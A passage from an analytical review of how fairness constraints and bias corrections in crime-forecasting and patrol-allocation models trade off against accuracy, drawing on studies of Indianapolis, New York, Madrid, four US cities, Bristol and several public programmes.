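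The fair model does not allow replacements to be chosen this way. It has only a few coefficients, which apply to the whole city, so reducing patrols in Black neighbourhoods means lowering the scores of dangerous and quiet cells alike. Part of the measured loss therefore probably comes from the method.

The formula for patrol per resident also has a loophole. A flagged cell where few people live adds little to any group's patrol, and F would be zero if police patrolled only uninhabited cells. The fair model moved hot spots towards downtown Indianapolis and to mostly White areas in the north and south. The shift towards downtown may be partly due to the loophole, but the loophole cannot explain the whole improvement, because the ratios between the groups also moved close to one.

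### A limit on stops in New York

Wheeler's study, first released as a preprint in 2018, measures the burden of policing by whom police stop. Minorities made up about 70% of New York's population but about 90% of the people police stopped. Their share of stops hardly changed when police made far fewer of them.

In *New preprint*, a summary of the study, Wheeler compares 500-metre cells by violent crime over twelve years and by the minority share of stops. An ordinary hot spot strategy would pick the 20 cells with the most crime. In 19 of these, minorities accounted for about 95% of stops or more, so extra stops there would raise the citywide minority share of stops.

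Wheeler's solution is a linear program, a method for finding the choice that maximises one sum while keeping others within limits. It can be written as follows:

maximise Σ DᵢCᵢ

subject to

Σ Dᵢ = 20

Σ DᵢSᵢMᵢ ≤ L × Σ DᵢSᵢ

Dᵢ = 0 or 1 for every cell

Dᵢ is 1 if police choose cell i and 0 otherwise. Cᵢ is the crime expected there, Sᵢ the expected number of stops, and Mᵢ the expected minority share of those stops. The first condition sets the number of cells, and the second keeps the minority share of all stops in the chosen cells at or below a limit L. If police make the same number of stops in every cell, L limits the average of Mᵢ across the chosen cells. Without the second condition, the program would pick the 20 cells with the most expected crime.

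With a limit of 80%, the chosen cells contained about 55% as much crime as the unconstrained top 20, so an average of 30 crimes per cell would fall to about 17.

Wheeler gives an example of an exchange that loses less accuracy. One area has 30 expected crimes and a 90% minority share of stops, while another has 28 expected crimes and a 50% share. Patrolling the second area instead of the first covers only two fewer expected crimes. If police started with 20 areas of the first kind, they would need five such exchanges to bring the average minority share from 90% to 80%, assuming equal numbers of stops in each area. Patrols would then cover 590 expected crimes instead of 600, a loss of less than 2%.

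New York evidently had few areas like the second one. For the loss to reach 45% of the crime, police would have to replace ten of the 20 areas with areas that have only 3 crimes instead of 30. The actual swaps probably varied a lot, but many must have been closer to 30 crimes for 3 than to 30 for 28.

Wheeler expects that matching the make-up of the resident population would reduce accuracy by a similar amount in many cities, and suggests the more modest aim of ensuring that a new patrol strategy does not worsen existing disparities. In New York, that would mean limiting the minority share to 90%. Suppose police patrolled the unconstrained top 20 areas on two days out of three and the areas chosen under the 80% limit on the third. If they made the same number of stops each day, the minority share would average 90%, and the patrolled areas would contain 85% as much crime as the top 20. A program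 with a 90% limit should do at least about as well, so avoiding further disparity would reduce the crime covered by roughly 15% or less.

The limit applies to the minority share of stops, not their number, so a department could meet it while stopping more people of every race. The limit also relies on past stops to predict future ones. If officers stopped fewer people for minor reasons in the busiest areas, they might reduce the burden on minorities without moving any patrols.

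### Penalty or constraint?

In *An example of soft constraints in linear programming*, Wheeler expects the Indianapolis penalty and the New York constraint to lead to similar results in practice. A penalty fixes how much accuracy can be given up for a given reduction in inequality, but not how much inequality remains, whereas a constraint fixes the amount of inequality and leaves that trade-off open.

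Suppose a city is willing to give up 0.1 crimes in an area for each percentage point by which the minority share of stops there falls. Replacing the 30-crime area with the 28-crime area lowers the share by 40 points. The city would give up as many as 4 crimes for that reduction and has to give up only 2, so it makes the exchange. If the alternative has only 3 crimes, the city would have to give up 27, so it refuses. Under a constraint, it would have to accept the second exchange too if no other way to meet the limit gave up fewer crimes.

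A penalty therefore keeps a city from losing a lot of accuracy for a small gain in fairness, but only if someone can choose a sensible weight for it. The weight in the Indianapolis model has no obvious meaning for a police chief, and its effect depends on the number of cells. If police patrolled twice as many cells and all the gaps in patrol per resident doubled, the penalty would quadruple. Wheeler prefers constraints partly because they avoid this tuning, and partly because they leave the forecast unchanged and affect only what police do with it. A department can then see which areas it passed over to meet the constraint and how much crime it expected in each. With the penalised model, a low score may mean that the cell is safe or that too many of its residents belong to a heavily patrolled group.

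A constraint can apply to the patrolled areas as a group instead of to each one separately. A department could satisfy an 80% limit by refusing to patrol any area above 80%, but it would usually do better to keep the most dangerous of those areas and balance them with others well below 80%. Wheeler demonstrates this with a simulation in which an agency chooses 100 of 1,000 tax returns to audit. Maximising the expected return gives an average probability of fraud of about 88%. Requiring an average of at least 90% reduces the expected return by only 0.8%, because the agency can still audit some less certain cases that involve a lot of money. The losses become severe when the required average is above about 91%.

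Wheeler recommends solving the program repeatedly with different limits and plotting the results, so decision-makers can see where the losses start to grow. In the tax example, each solution takes about a second.

A penalty on the difference between groups can also reward making one group worse off. Wheeler (2022), in *optimal and fair spatial siting*, chose five service locations in Dallas, first by minimising average travel and then by minimising

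White distance + minority distance + |White distance − minority distance|

White residents travelled 3.25 miles on average in the first version and 3.5 miles in the second, while minority residents travelled about 3.6 miles in both. The gap almost closed, mostly because White residents travelled farther. Wheeler thought the trade-off was probably worthwhile, but someone who cares mainly about how far minority residents travel would see little benefit. In policing, a penalty on unequal patrol can likewise be lowered either by stopping fewer Black residents or by stopping more White ones.

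### Several sets of hot spots to choose from

A city council may not know which limit or penalty it wants until it has seen the alternatives. *FiSH* (Deepak P, 2021) describes a method that produces several candidate sets of hot spots, ranging from the most noteworthy to the most representative.

The method starts with a ranked list of hot spots and scores each possible set in two ways. The first score adds up the ranks, so the top five get 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, the best possible score for a set of five. The second measures how much the people in the chosen hot spots differ from the whole population in traits such as ethnicity or religion. A set is worth considering only if no other set beats it on one score without doing worse on the other. These sets form the Pareto frontier.

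Checking every set quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 850 million ways to choose 10 hot spots from 40. FiSH therefore builds the sets one hot spot at a time. It starts with single hot spots and keeps a few that lie at different points along the frontier. It then adds one more hot spot to each of these in every way the search allows, again keeps a few of the results, and repeats this until the sets are large enough.

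In a test that chose five hot spots from 20, FiSH took 23 seconds and an exhaustive search took almost two hours. FiSH suggested five sets, and 99.5% of all possible sets were worse than at least one of them. The figure for the five sets from the exhaustive search was 99.8%. The data came from a survey in India, where the hot spots were places with many people on low incomes and the protected traits were caste and religion. The test shows that the search works, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy police would lose by choosing hot spots fairly.

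Adding up ranks is a poor way to measure the loss of accuracy because ranks don't show how much crime differs between areas. Moving ten places down the list might mean going from 30 crimes to 28 in a city with many similar areas, while moving down one place might mean going from 30 to 3 if crime is concentrated in a few. Police would need to use expected crimes instead of ranks, as Wheeler does. When crime and the racial limit are both sums over areas, a linear programming solver can also find the best set of areas without checking every combination.

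### Why the loss is steep in some cities and mild in others

A study of Madrid shows how cheap a large improvement can be. Liberatore, Camacho-Collados and Quijano-Sánchez (2021), in *Equity in the Police Districting Problem*, divided the patrol time in the city's Central District between 111 census areas. They scored each plan on two criteria:

- Service compares each area's patrol time with its share of recorded thefts. The score is that of the worst-served area.
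- Balance compares the patrol time that reaches each group with the group's share of the population. The score is that of the group with the least patrol for its size. The eight groups are defined by region of birth.

Both scores stay below 1 because officers spend part of each shift walking between areas. The table gives the service scores for six patrol districts.

| Shift | Best service, whatever the balance | Service with balance about 1% below its best | Service with the best balance |
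|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday night | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Sunday morning | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Monday afternoon | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

On Saturday night in Madrid, the plan with the best service had a balance of only 0.52. Raising the balance to 0.90 reduced service by only about 9%. Nearly all the loss in service came from raising it further to the maximum of 0.91, which left at least one area with almost no patrol relative to its thefts.

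These figures are approximate because the solver ran out of time before finding the best plans. Liberatore and colleagues also used the thefts recorded in each shift both to draw up that shift's plan and to score it, so they were planning with perfect knowledge of where thefts would occur. The Madrid study therefore tests how to share patrols, not how accurately a fairer model forecasts crime.

The difference between Madrid and the American cities can be understood through a simple formula:

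share of crime kept = 1 − f × (1 − r)

Here f is the share of the original crime that lies in the areas police give up, and r is the crime in the replacement areas divided by the crime in the areas they replace.

Segregation mainly affects f. If every cell had the same racial mix as the city, any choice of cells would satisfy demographic parity, and f would be zero. In a city that is half White and half Black, with no mixed cells, the 20 busiest cells might all be in Black neighbourhoods. If these cells had equal populations and equal crime, police would have to give up ten of them to achieve parity, so f would be one half. Liberatore and colleagues expect the trade-off to be less favourable in cities more segregated than central Madrid.

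The value of r depends on how steeply crime falls beyond the worst areas. If the ten busiest White cells have 25 crimes each and the Black cells have 30, evenly split patrols cover 92% of the crime they would cover without the parity rule. If the White cells have only 3 crimes each, they cover 55%, the same as in New York. Parity reduces accuracy most when crime is concentrated in a few cells that are all home to the same group.

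Choosing more areas can increase or reduce the loss. Suppose New York had only five of Wheeler's 28-crime areas, and every other area with a 50% minority share of stops had 3 crimes. A department choosing 20 areas with 30 crimes each needs five exchanges to lower the minority share from 90% to 80%, and loses less than 2% of the crime. A department choosing 40 such areas needs ten exchanges. Only five of these can use the 28-crime areas, and the other five lose 27 crimes each, so the department loses 12% of the crime.

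As police patrol more areas, they reach quieter ones, which can be given up with less loss of accuracy. If they could patrol the whole city equally, every group would get the same amount of patrol per resident, and no area would have to be given up for another. The area flagged in Indianapolis was only 4.5 square kilometres. Patrols could therefore catch a lot of crime per hour, but the model was selecting from the city's highest-crime cells, and replacing one of these to even out patrols could mean patrolling a much less dangerous place.

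Another advantage in Madrid was that police could divide their time among all the areas. The models for Indianapolis and New York either include a cell or leave it out. A department that divides its patrol time can send somewhat fewer officers to the busiest places without abandoning them.

### Later tests

No published study appears to have repeated the Indianapolis experiment with the same model in another city. Einarsson and colleagues also aimed for demographic parity but left exact parity to future work.

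The closest thing to a replication is an undergraduate thesis from the University of Maryland. Arellano, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cleansing Data and Bias within Predictive Policing Algorithms*, forecast crime in Montgomery County, Maryland, and in Chicago and San Francisco. They combined several neural networks and statistical models, flagged the top 100 cells each day and fitted the forecast by minimising

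λF − PAI

F again adds up squared differences in patrol between groups, and λ is the weight on fairness.

In Montgomery County, the PAI was 19.5 when the fairness penalty had its initial weight of 50,000. Doubling the weight reduced the PAI by 15%, to 16.6, and multiplying the weight by ten reduced the PAI by 41%. These are large increases in weight, because the penalty was already equivalent to about 7.5 points of PAI at the initial weight. The students did not train a model without the penalty, so the full loss of accuracy may be larger.

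Their penalised forecast still did slightly better than their implementation of PredPol's model, with a PAI of 19.5 against 18.2 in Montgomery County and 9.2 against 9.0 in Chicago. The difference in San Francisco was not statistically significant. The thesis gives PredPol's score there as 1.6, against 16.3 for the penalised forecast, but the 1.6 probably has a misplaced decimal point.

The thesis concludes that the new model was both fairer and at least as accurate. But the gain in fairness was small. F was 6–10% lower than PredPol's, but because F is a sum of squares, the gaps were only about 3–5% narrower. Better forecasting methods may also have made up for accuracy lost to the penalty. If so, the same methods would have been even more accurate without it.

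The formula printed in the thesis has a more serious problem. It divides the number of people from each group who live in flagged cells by the city's total population, whereas Mohler and colleagues divide it by the group's own population in the city. F is then zero when equal numbers of people from each group live in flagged cells, so smaller groups receive more patrol per person. If the students used the formula as printed, their results do not measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring demographic parity.

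Comparing different forecasting methods can also hide the trade-off. In simulations of policing in Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and racial fairness across algorithms, crime types and numbers of officers. But forecasts with larger gaps between neighbourhoods tended to be less accurate, especially when there were more officers to allocate. These results are consistent with the losses in Indianapolis, where the researchers compared versions of one model with and without a fairness penalty. A city that replaces an inaccurate and unfair forecast may improve both accuracy and fairness. In Madrid, the police's existing patrol districts did worse than the new plans on both service and balance.

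## How much accuracy is lost when machine-learning forecasts are corrected for bias?

Correcting a machine-learning forecast for bias can reduce its accuracy by anything from almost nothing to more than half. Wu and Frias-Martinez used two methods to correct next-day crime forecasts for four American cities. The corrections lowered the F1 score by 9–55% for violent crime, and by less than 5% in six of eight cases for property crime. Researchers who corrected forecasts for other public programmes, such as housing inspections, removed large disparities with hardly any loss of accuracy. The method of correction and the definition of fairness probably explain much of the difference, though the rarity of crime seems to matter too.

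### Two ways to correct a neural network

The four cities were Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago, and the data came from 2020. Baltimore is about 62% Black, Minneapolis is 60% White, and Austin is a third Hispanic. Chicago has White, Black and Hispanic populations of similar size.

For each census tract, a neural network separately predicts the next day's property crimes and violent crimes. The inputs are recent daily crime counts, the day of the week and ten measures of people's movements, such as how many people travel into the tract and from how many other tracts. The movement data come from mobile phones belonging to about 10% of the US population. The network also receives this information for the eight nearest tracts.

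The model flags a tract if its predicted crime is above the city's average for that day. A flag is correct if police recorded at least one crime there. The researchers fitted the models to the first seven months of the year and tested them on the last five.

The first correction is a fairness penalty. The neutral network minimises the average squared error of its predicted counts. The penalised network must also keep down, for each day,

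|predicted crimes per minority resident − predicted crimes per White resident| ÷ all recorded crimes

"Minority" covers Black, Hispanic and Asian residents together. The formula divides each tract's predicted crimes between the groups according to their share of the residents. Suppose a city has two tracts of 4,000 people each. The first is 75% minority with 4 predicted crimes, and the second is 25% minority with 2. Minority residents then have 3.5 predicted crimes per 4,000 people and White residents have 2.5. To close the gap, the network would have to predict the same number of crimes in both tracts, no matter how much their crime records differ.

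The penalty comes from research on forecasting demand for new transport services. The penalty pools the three minority groups, so high predictions for Black neighbourhoods can cancel out low predictions for Asian ones.

The second correction tries to allow for crimes that never reach police records. It assumes that

recorded crimes = actual crimes × reporting rate

One branch of the network estimates the actual number of crimes from past crime and movement. A second branch estimates the reporting rate, a number between 0 and 1, from census features that earlier research had linked to under-reporting. These are poverty and unemployment for property crime, and poverty and six other features for violent crime, including the share of residents born abroad and the share of households headed by women with children.

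During training, the network multiplies its estimates of actual crime and the reporting rate, then compares the result with recorded crime. When it makes forecasts, it flags tracts by estimated actual crime alone. For example, it might estimate 3 actual crimes and a reporting rate of 40% in one tract, and 2 crimes and a rate of 75% in another. The first tract has fewer expected records (1.2 against 1.5) but ranks higher in the corrected forecast.

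### Losses in the four cities

The table gives the average F1 scores, with the loss relative to the neutral model in brackets. The rows run from the most common outcome to the rarest.

| | Tracts with a crime on an average day | Neutral model | With penalty | With reporting branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis, property | 39% | 0.543 | 0.538 (1%) | 0.444 (18%) |
| Austin, property | 35% | 0.576 | 0.575 (0.2%) | 0.559 (3%) |
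| Baltimore, property | 24% | 0.405 | 0.403 (0.5%) | 0.386 (5%) |
| Baltimore, violent | 22% | 0.410 | 0.372 (9%) | 0.366 (11%) |
| Chicago, property | 21% | 0.362 | 0.315 (13%) | 0.362 (0%) |
| Minneapolis, violent | 12% | 0.331 | 0.213 (36%) | 0.287 (13%) |
| Chicago, violent | 11% | 0.286 | 0.199 (30%) | 0.215 (25%) |
| Austin, violent | 5% | 0.201 | 0.090 (55%) | 0.151 (25%) |

The first column averages the study's figures for August to December. The paper describes them as shares of tracts with a crime during the month, but they make sense only as daily averages, since nearly every tract in Chicago would have a property crime in a month.

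The penalty reduced accuracy more for rarer crimes, with only small exceptions. The formula may partly explain this. The penalty divides by the number of recorded crimes, so halving every count in a city would leave it unchanged but shrink the squared errors. A penalty with a fixed weight therefore has more influence on forecasts of rare crimes. Wu and Frias-Martinez give results for only one version of the penalty in each city, so a lighter penalty might have preserved much more accuracy.

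For violent crime, the penalised forecasts kept little of their value as measured by F1. A model that flagged every tract every day would catch all crimes, and its precision would equal the share of tracts with a crime. Its F1 for violent crime would be about 0.10 in Austin, 0.20 in Chicago and 0.21 in Minneapolis, nearly the same as the penalised model's. A forecast with the same F1 but far fewer flags would still be more useful to police, who cannot patrol everywhere. But the 55% loss in Austin erased the neutral model's entire lead in F1 over flagging every tract.

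These F1 losses are not directly comparable with the PAI losses in Indianapolis. If two versions of a model flag the same number of tracts, a 30% lower F1 means 30% fewer correct flags. But these models flag every tract above the daily average, so a correction can change how many tracts they flag as well as which ones, and part of the loss may come from the change in number.

The F1 score also counts only recorded crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that in the COMPAS data, biased records make fairness appear to reduce accuracy more than it does.

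### Better forecasting can hide the loss

The movement data accounted for some of the neutral model's accuracy. The model's F1 for violent crime was higher than that of a network that used only past crime, by 11% in Baltimore and Minneapolis, 36% in Chicago and 62% in Austin. The reporting branch cancelled all of this gain in Baltimore and Minneapolis, nearly all of it in Chicago and about two-thirds of it in Austin.

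The results for property crime were more mixed. After the correction, the forecasts for Chicago kept all of the accuracy gained from the movement data, and those for Baltimore and Austin kept more than half. In Minneapolis, the movement data had raised accuracy by only 0.010, and the correction lowered it by 0.099.

A city that introduced the movement data and the bias correction together might overlook the accuracy lost to the correction, because its forecasts of violent crime might be about as accurate as before. The forecasts would have been more accurate with the movement data alone.

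The same problem affects the comparison with PredPol's model in the undergraduate thesis by Arellano and colleagues, because their penalised forecast also used a different method, combining eight models. Their forecast was also less stable. In Montgomery County, its PAI changed by an average of 1.32 from week to week, compared with 0.30 for PredPol's model. Its PAI was about 1.3 higher on average than that of PredPol's model, so it may well have done worse in some weeks.

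The students could not afford the computing power to retrain their model daily, as PredPol does, so they forecast a week at a time. They doubted that police departments could afford daily retraining either. Simpler statistical models performed about as well as the neural networks, so a department might get most of the benefit from a cheaper method that is easier to explain.

### How much fairer did the forecasts become?

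In 2023, the two researchers who ran the four-city study and two colleagues audited neural networks that forecast crime. According to Wu and Frias-Martinez's summary, the team found that unfair predictions for minority groups were widespread and attributed them to bias in the crime data. The bias appeared to be worse for violent crime than for property crime, and for Black and Hispanic residents than for Asian residents.

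To see whether the corrections helped, the researchers compared each of these three groups with White residents on four measures: flags per resident, false positive rate, false negative rate and flags per crime. Across four cities, this gave 48 comparisons for each type of crime. They counted a comparison as improved if the gap shrank by more than 5%.

| | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
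| Penalty compared with neutral model | 58% improved | 71% improved |
| Reporting branch compared with neutral model | 69% improved | 85% improved |
| Reporting branch compared with penalty | 65% improved | 40% improved |
| Reporting branch compared with past-crime-only model | 58% improved | 54% improved |

The least encouraging result, in the last row, is for violent crime. The network with both movement data and the reporting branch was only slightly fairer than the simple network with neither, and about as accurate in three of the four cities. Adding movement data had apparently made the forecasts more accurate but less fair, and the correction then reversed much of both effects.

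The reporting branch most often improved flags per resident and false positive rates, in 83% of comparisons for property crime and 92% for violent crime. It improved false negative rates in only 50% of comparisons for property crime and 75% for violent crime. It would therefore help a city less if residents worry mainly about crimes the forecast misses than if they worry about needless patrols.

Fairness tended to improve more when more accuracy was lost. In Minneapolis, the reporting branch reduced the F1 score for property crime by 18% and improved fairness in 92% of comparisons. In Chicago, it did not reduce accuracy and improved fairness in 58% of comparisons.

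These percentages count improvements without measuring their size, so a gap that shrank by 6% counts as much as one that disappeared. The test as printed can also count a larger gap as an improvement, because it divides the new gap by the old one and accepts any result below 0.95, including negative ones. If Black residents had 20% more flags than White residents before the correction and 60% fewer after it, the result would be −3, an improvement by this test even though the inequality had tripled. The analysis may have used absolute values, but the printed formula does not include them.

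The study's formula for flags per resident contains a misprint: it counts tracts with a crime instead of flagged tracts. This probably did not affect these results, because no correction could have narrowed the gap if the study had used the printed formula.

Wu and Frias-Martinez report that the correction reduced the share of minority residents living in flagged tracts, which raises a more serious question about what the reporting branch learned. If victims in poor neighbourhoods report fewer crimes, correcting for this should raise the predictions there. In many American cities these neighbourhoods are disproportionately minority, so the share might be expected to rise.

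One possible explanation is that police records show only actual crime multiplied by the reporting rate. A tract with 1.2 recorded crimes could have 3 actual crimes and a 40% reporting rate, or 1.5 actual crimes and an 80% rate. If poor tracts have more recorded crime than their recent counts and visitor numbers would suggest, the network can fit this by giving them a high reporting rate. Leaving that rate out of the forecast then lowers their scores. The correction may therefore have made the forecasts fairer by removing the effect of poverty, without uncovering any unreported crime. The researchers had no data on actual crime to check this.

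### Corrections that failed in Bristol

A correction can also leave a forecast as unfair as before. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct predictions of annual crime rates in Bristol, England. They had 2,481 records covering several types of crime in the city's 34 wards, or voting districts, from 2016 to 2022. The features covered religion, ethnicity, jobs, school absence, free school meals and youth offending.

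Four kinds of model predicted the 2022 crime rates with an average error of 3.5 to 5.3 crimes per 1,000 residents. To test fairness, the researchers compared the average errors in wards with a high and a low share of a given group. The gap was largest for Chinese residents, at 12 to 20 crimes per 1,000 depending on the model.

They tried four standard corrections, all of which change the training data or how much each record counts:

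- Oversampling copies records from the smaller set of wards until both sets are equally large.
- Mixup creates artificial records by averaging pairs of real ones from the same set.
- Perturbation copies records and adds small random changes to their features.
- Reweighting gives records from the smaller set more influence. If it contains a tenth of the data, each of its records counts nine times as much as one from the larger set.

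The detailed results cover 128 tests, which combine four ethnic and religious groups, four models, four corrections and two ways of dividing the data. The gap in errors fell by more than 25% in only nine tests. Three of these were among the 64 in which the researchers trained the models on earlier years and predicted 2022, as a city would have to. The other six were among the 64 in which they divided the records at random.

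Some corrections made the forecast much less fair. With perturbation, the neural network's gap for Buddhist residents rose from 3.6 to 10.5.

Bo and colleagues blame the data more than the algorithms. Between 2016 and 2022, 58% of the features changed significantly. The government widened eligibility for free school meals in 2018, and crime fell sharply during the pandemic lockdowns. The figures on ethnicity and religion came from the 2021 census, so they did not show how the wards changed from year to year. Balancing the training data cannot correct for differences between those data and the year being forecast. The four-city study may have had a similar problem, since its training data covered the first months of the pandemic.

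Deleting ethnicity and religion from the features did not help either. In one test, the gap for Chinese residents was 13.4 with these features and 13.5 without them.

The way the researchers divided the wards may also have contributed to the failures. They separated the low and high groups at the midpoint between the lowest and highest share in any ward. Most wards were less than 1% Chinese, while Central ward was 7.6%, so the midpoint was close to 4%. The high group therefore probably contained little more than Central, and copying or reweighting Central's records adds no information about how crime there will change. The gap may also have little to do with ethnicity, because a city centre attracts many visitors and its crime rate per resident is high and hard to predict.

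The Bristol study does not report how the corrections affected overall accuracy, but it shows that a city should check whether a correction works on its own data before giving up any accuracy for it. The check should also cover combinations of traits. In one test, the error gap for African residents was only 0.04, but when the researchers also divided the wards by religion, wards with a high share of African residents had gaps averaging 4.5.

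### Treating neighbouring cells alike

Some corrections do not use race at all. Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2022), in *Models and Mechanisms for Spatial Data Fairness*, object to sharp boundaries on a map, where people on one side of a street are treated very differently from their neighbours on the other. For every pair of cells, they require that

difference in scores ≤ c × distance between the cells

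The strictest version sets c to 1. With distance measured in city widths, two cells 0.01 apart can then differ in predicted risk by at most one percentage point. With c = 10, they can differ by up to ten percentage points.

The researchers tested this on crime in Chicago in 2015. They divided the city into a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, fitted a model to data from January to November, and estimated the probability of crime in each cell in December. They assumed a police budget would be divided in proportion to these probabilities. Before any correction, 44% of the constraints failed the strict test.

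The correction replaces the scores with a smooth surface, which is a polynomial in the cell's coordinates. Its coefficients are limited so that the surface cannot rise or fall too steeply. With a polynomial of degree 15 and values of the parameter c above 10, over 70% of the constraints held, up from 56%. Lowering c made the scores fairer but moved them further from the original model's scores.

Shaham and colleagues conclude that their method achieves fairness without sacrificing usefulness. But they measure usefulness by how closely the new scores match the old ones, which does not show how many crimes patrols would miss. The loss of accuracy could be large, because crime clusters on a few blocks and smoothed scores can hardly distinguish one block from those around it. Smoothing also does not necessarily reduce racial disparities. In a segregated city, the scores could still be high throughout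 a Black district and low throughout a White one, changing gradually in between.

### Public programmes with almost no loss

The best evidence that forecasts can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy comes from outside policing. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four programmes that cannot help everyone in need and use forecasts to decide whom to help first.

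| Programme | What the model predicts | Selected | Share with this outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 500 people | 12% | White and non-White people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 500 buildings | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students in El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 students | 25% | Students much older than their classmates and others |
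| Help for school projects on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose | Not fully funded within four months | 1,000 projects | 24% | Poorer and richer schools |

The correction was meant to equalise recall, so that each programme would reach the same share of those in need in every group. Suppose 200 White and 200 Black people will return to jail, and a programme can contact 100 people. The model's top 100 include 40 of these White people and 20 of these Black people, so recall is 20% for White people and 10% for Black people. The correction raises the cutoff for White people and lowers it for Black people until the list includes about 30 people from each group who will return to jail. If people near the two cutoffs are about equally likely to return to jail, precision, the share of people on the list who will return, stays close to 60%.

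The researchers chose the number of places for each group using data from one period and tested the result on a later period. Before the correction, recall was 50% higher for White people than for others in Kansas, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. Afterwards, the disparities mostly disappeared. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence on its own, because there were only five to ten test periods per programme, but the estimated losses were also tiny. In Kansas, the result also held for longer and shorter lists.

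Other methods did much worse on the same data. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) found that resampling the training data reduced disparities in some programmes but not in others. Resampling also had mixed results in Bristol. Adding a fairness constraint during training helped only slightly in three programmes and made the disparity worse in El Salvador. The researchers also trained many models without any correction and looked for one that happened to be fair. For the crowdfunding projects, choosing such a model removed the disparity but lost nearly half the precision, whereas separate cutoffs removed it with almost no loss of precision.

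### Why crime forecasts may lose more

The same programme could lose nearly half its precision or almost none, depending on the method, so some of the losses in the four cities probably come from the method chosen. Lamba and colleagues suggest that constraints during training failed because they equalised error rates at the classifier's usual cutoff, whereas the programmes selected only the few hundred or few thousand cases at the top of the list. Similarly, the four-city penalty equalises predicted crime per resident, but patrols depend on which tracts are flagged as exceeding the average. The penalty can therefore reduce accuracy and narrow the gap in predicted counts without making the flags much more equal.

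The programmes also pursued equal recall, which is less demanding than demographic parity because it allows a group with more need to receive more help. In the example of areas A and B, the neutral forecast already has equal recall, while demographic parity would require moving 90 of B's flags to A. The four-city penalty is closer to demographic parity, because it pushes predicted crime per resident towards equality even where recorded crime differs.

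Rodolfa and colleagues offer two further explanations for their results. Their models may have predicted about equally well for each group, so equalising recall did not require accepting many poor predictions from one group. And because the programmes could help only a small share of those in need, there were many strong candidates just below the cutoff. For example, a list of 500 people with a precision of 60% contains 300 correct predictions. If fairness requires replacing 50 people who have a 55% risk with 50 who have a 50% risk, the number of correct predictions falls by 2.5 on average, a loss of less than 1%.

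Patrols often have fewer good substitutes, as the large loss in New York suggests.

The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how common the predicted event is. Violations were common in San Jose, so an inspector who skipped one risky building could easily find another, and the model lost almost no accuracy. Property crime in Austin and Minneapolis was nearly as common, and the penalty reduced accuracy there by 1% or less. Segregation separates groups on a map, but forecasting places instead of people doesn't explain the difference, because the San Jose model also ranked places and compared neighbourhoods.

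However, rarity cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy. In Kansas, 12% of people returned to jail, and about the same share of Minneapolis tracts had a violent crime on an average day. Correcting the Kansas forecast barely reduced its accuracy, while the penalty in Minneapolis reduced accuracy by 36%. Testing separate cutoffs for different areas of Minneapolis would help show how much of that loss was avoidable, but Wu and Frias-Martinez did not do this.

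## What does it cost to give offences in every district the same chance of detection?

The public programmes that removed disparities with almost no loss all tried to reach the same share of people in need in every group. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to policing by requiring that an offence be equally likely to be detected in every district. Under this rule, officers detect almost as many offences overall if they can recognise offenders, but may detect far fewer if they stop people at random.

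Suppose police assign vᵢ officers to district i, where cᵢ offences occur that day. The chance of detection in the district is

fᵢ = average over days of (offences detected ÷ cᵢ)

An allocation is α-fair if the chance of detecting an offence differs by at most α between any two districts. With α = 0.05, the rule allows police to detect 40% of offences in one district and 45% in another. The price of fairness is the most offences police can detect without the rule, divided by the most they can detect with it. A price of 1 means the rule does not reduce detections, and a price of 2 means it halves them.

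The rule concerns only offenders. It doesn't limit how often police stop innocent people, which is why Elzayn and colleagues call it a minimal definition.

### Two models of detection

How many officers a district needs depends on how well they find offenders. Elzayn and colleagues consider two extremes.

| | Random stops | Unerring officers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom police stop | Any resident, with equal probability | Only offenders |
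| Offenders found | Stops × offenders ÷ residents, on average | The number of officers or of offenders, whichever is smaller |
| What equal detection requires | Stops in proportion to residents | Officers roughly in proportion to offences |

Real officers choose whom to stop better than chance but not perfectly. Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, in *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?*, examined police stops in 2020, when the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's death led officers to make far fewer of them. The share of stops that turned up contraband generally rose. If officers stopped people at random, that share would not depend on the number of stops, and if they never made mistakes, it would always be 100%.

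### The loss with random stops

Two districts have 1,000 residents each, with 10 offenders in the first and 2 in the second. Police make 100 stops.

| Stops in the first district | Stops in the second | Chance of detection | Offenders found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10% and 0% | 1.0 |
| 75 | 25 | 7.5% and 2.5% | 0.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 5% and 5% | 0.6 |

Requiring equal detection rates in the two districts reduces the number of offenders found by 40%. Allowing the rates to differ by five percentage points halves that loss. If they may differ by ten points, the rule has no effect, because police cannot stop more than 10% of either district.

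With random stops, equal detection means equal patrol per resident, the standard that greatly reduced accuracy in Indianapolis. Police keep a share of their detections equal to the city's average rate of offending divided by the rate in the worst district, which here is 0.6% ÷ 1%, or 60%. If the worst district had three times the average rate, police would lose two-thirds of their detections.

Elzayn and colleagues prove that the price can never exceed

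M ÷ (m₁ + α(M − m₁))

where M is the city's population and m₁ is the population of the district with the highest rate of offending. The proof assumes that police make no more stops than any district has residents. For 21 districts of equal size, the limit is 21 if detection must be exactly equal and 10.5 with a tolerance of five points. Exact equality costs this much only if all the offenders are in one district, so that 20 of every 21 stops are wasted.

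Even the 40% loss in the example is measured against an extreme plan, since no police department would make all its stops in one district. If police had previously divided their stops in proportion to offenders, they would have found 0.87 offenders on average, and moving to equal detection would reduce that by 31%.

### The loss with unerring officers

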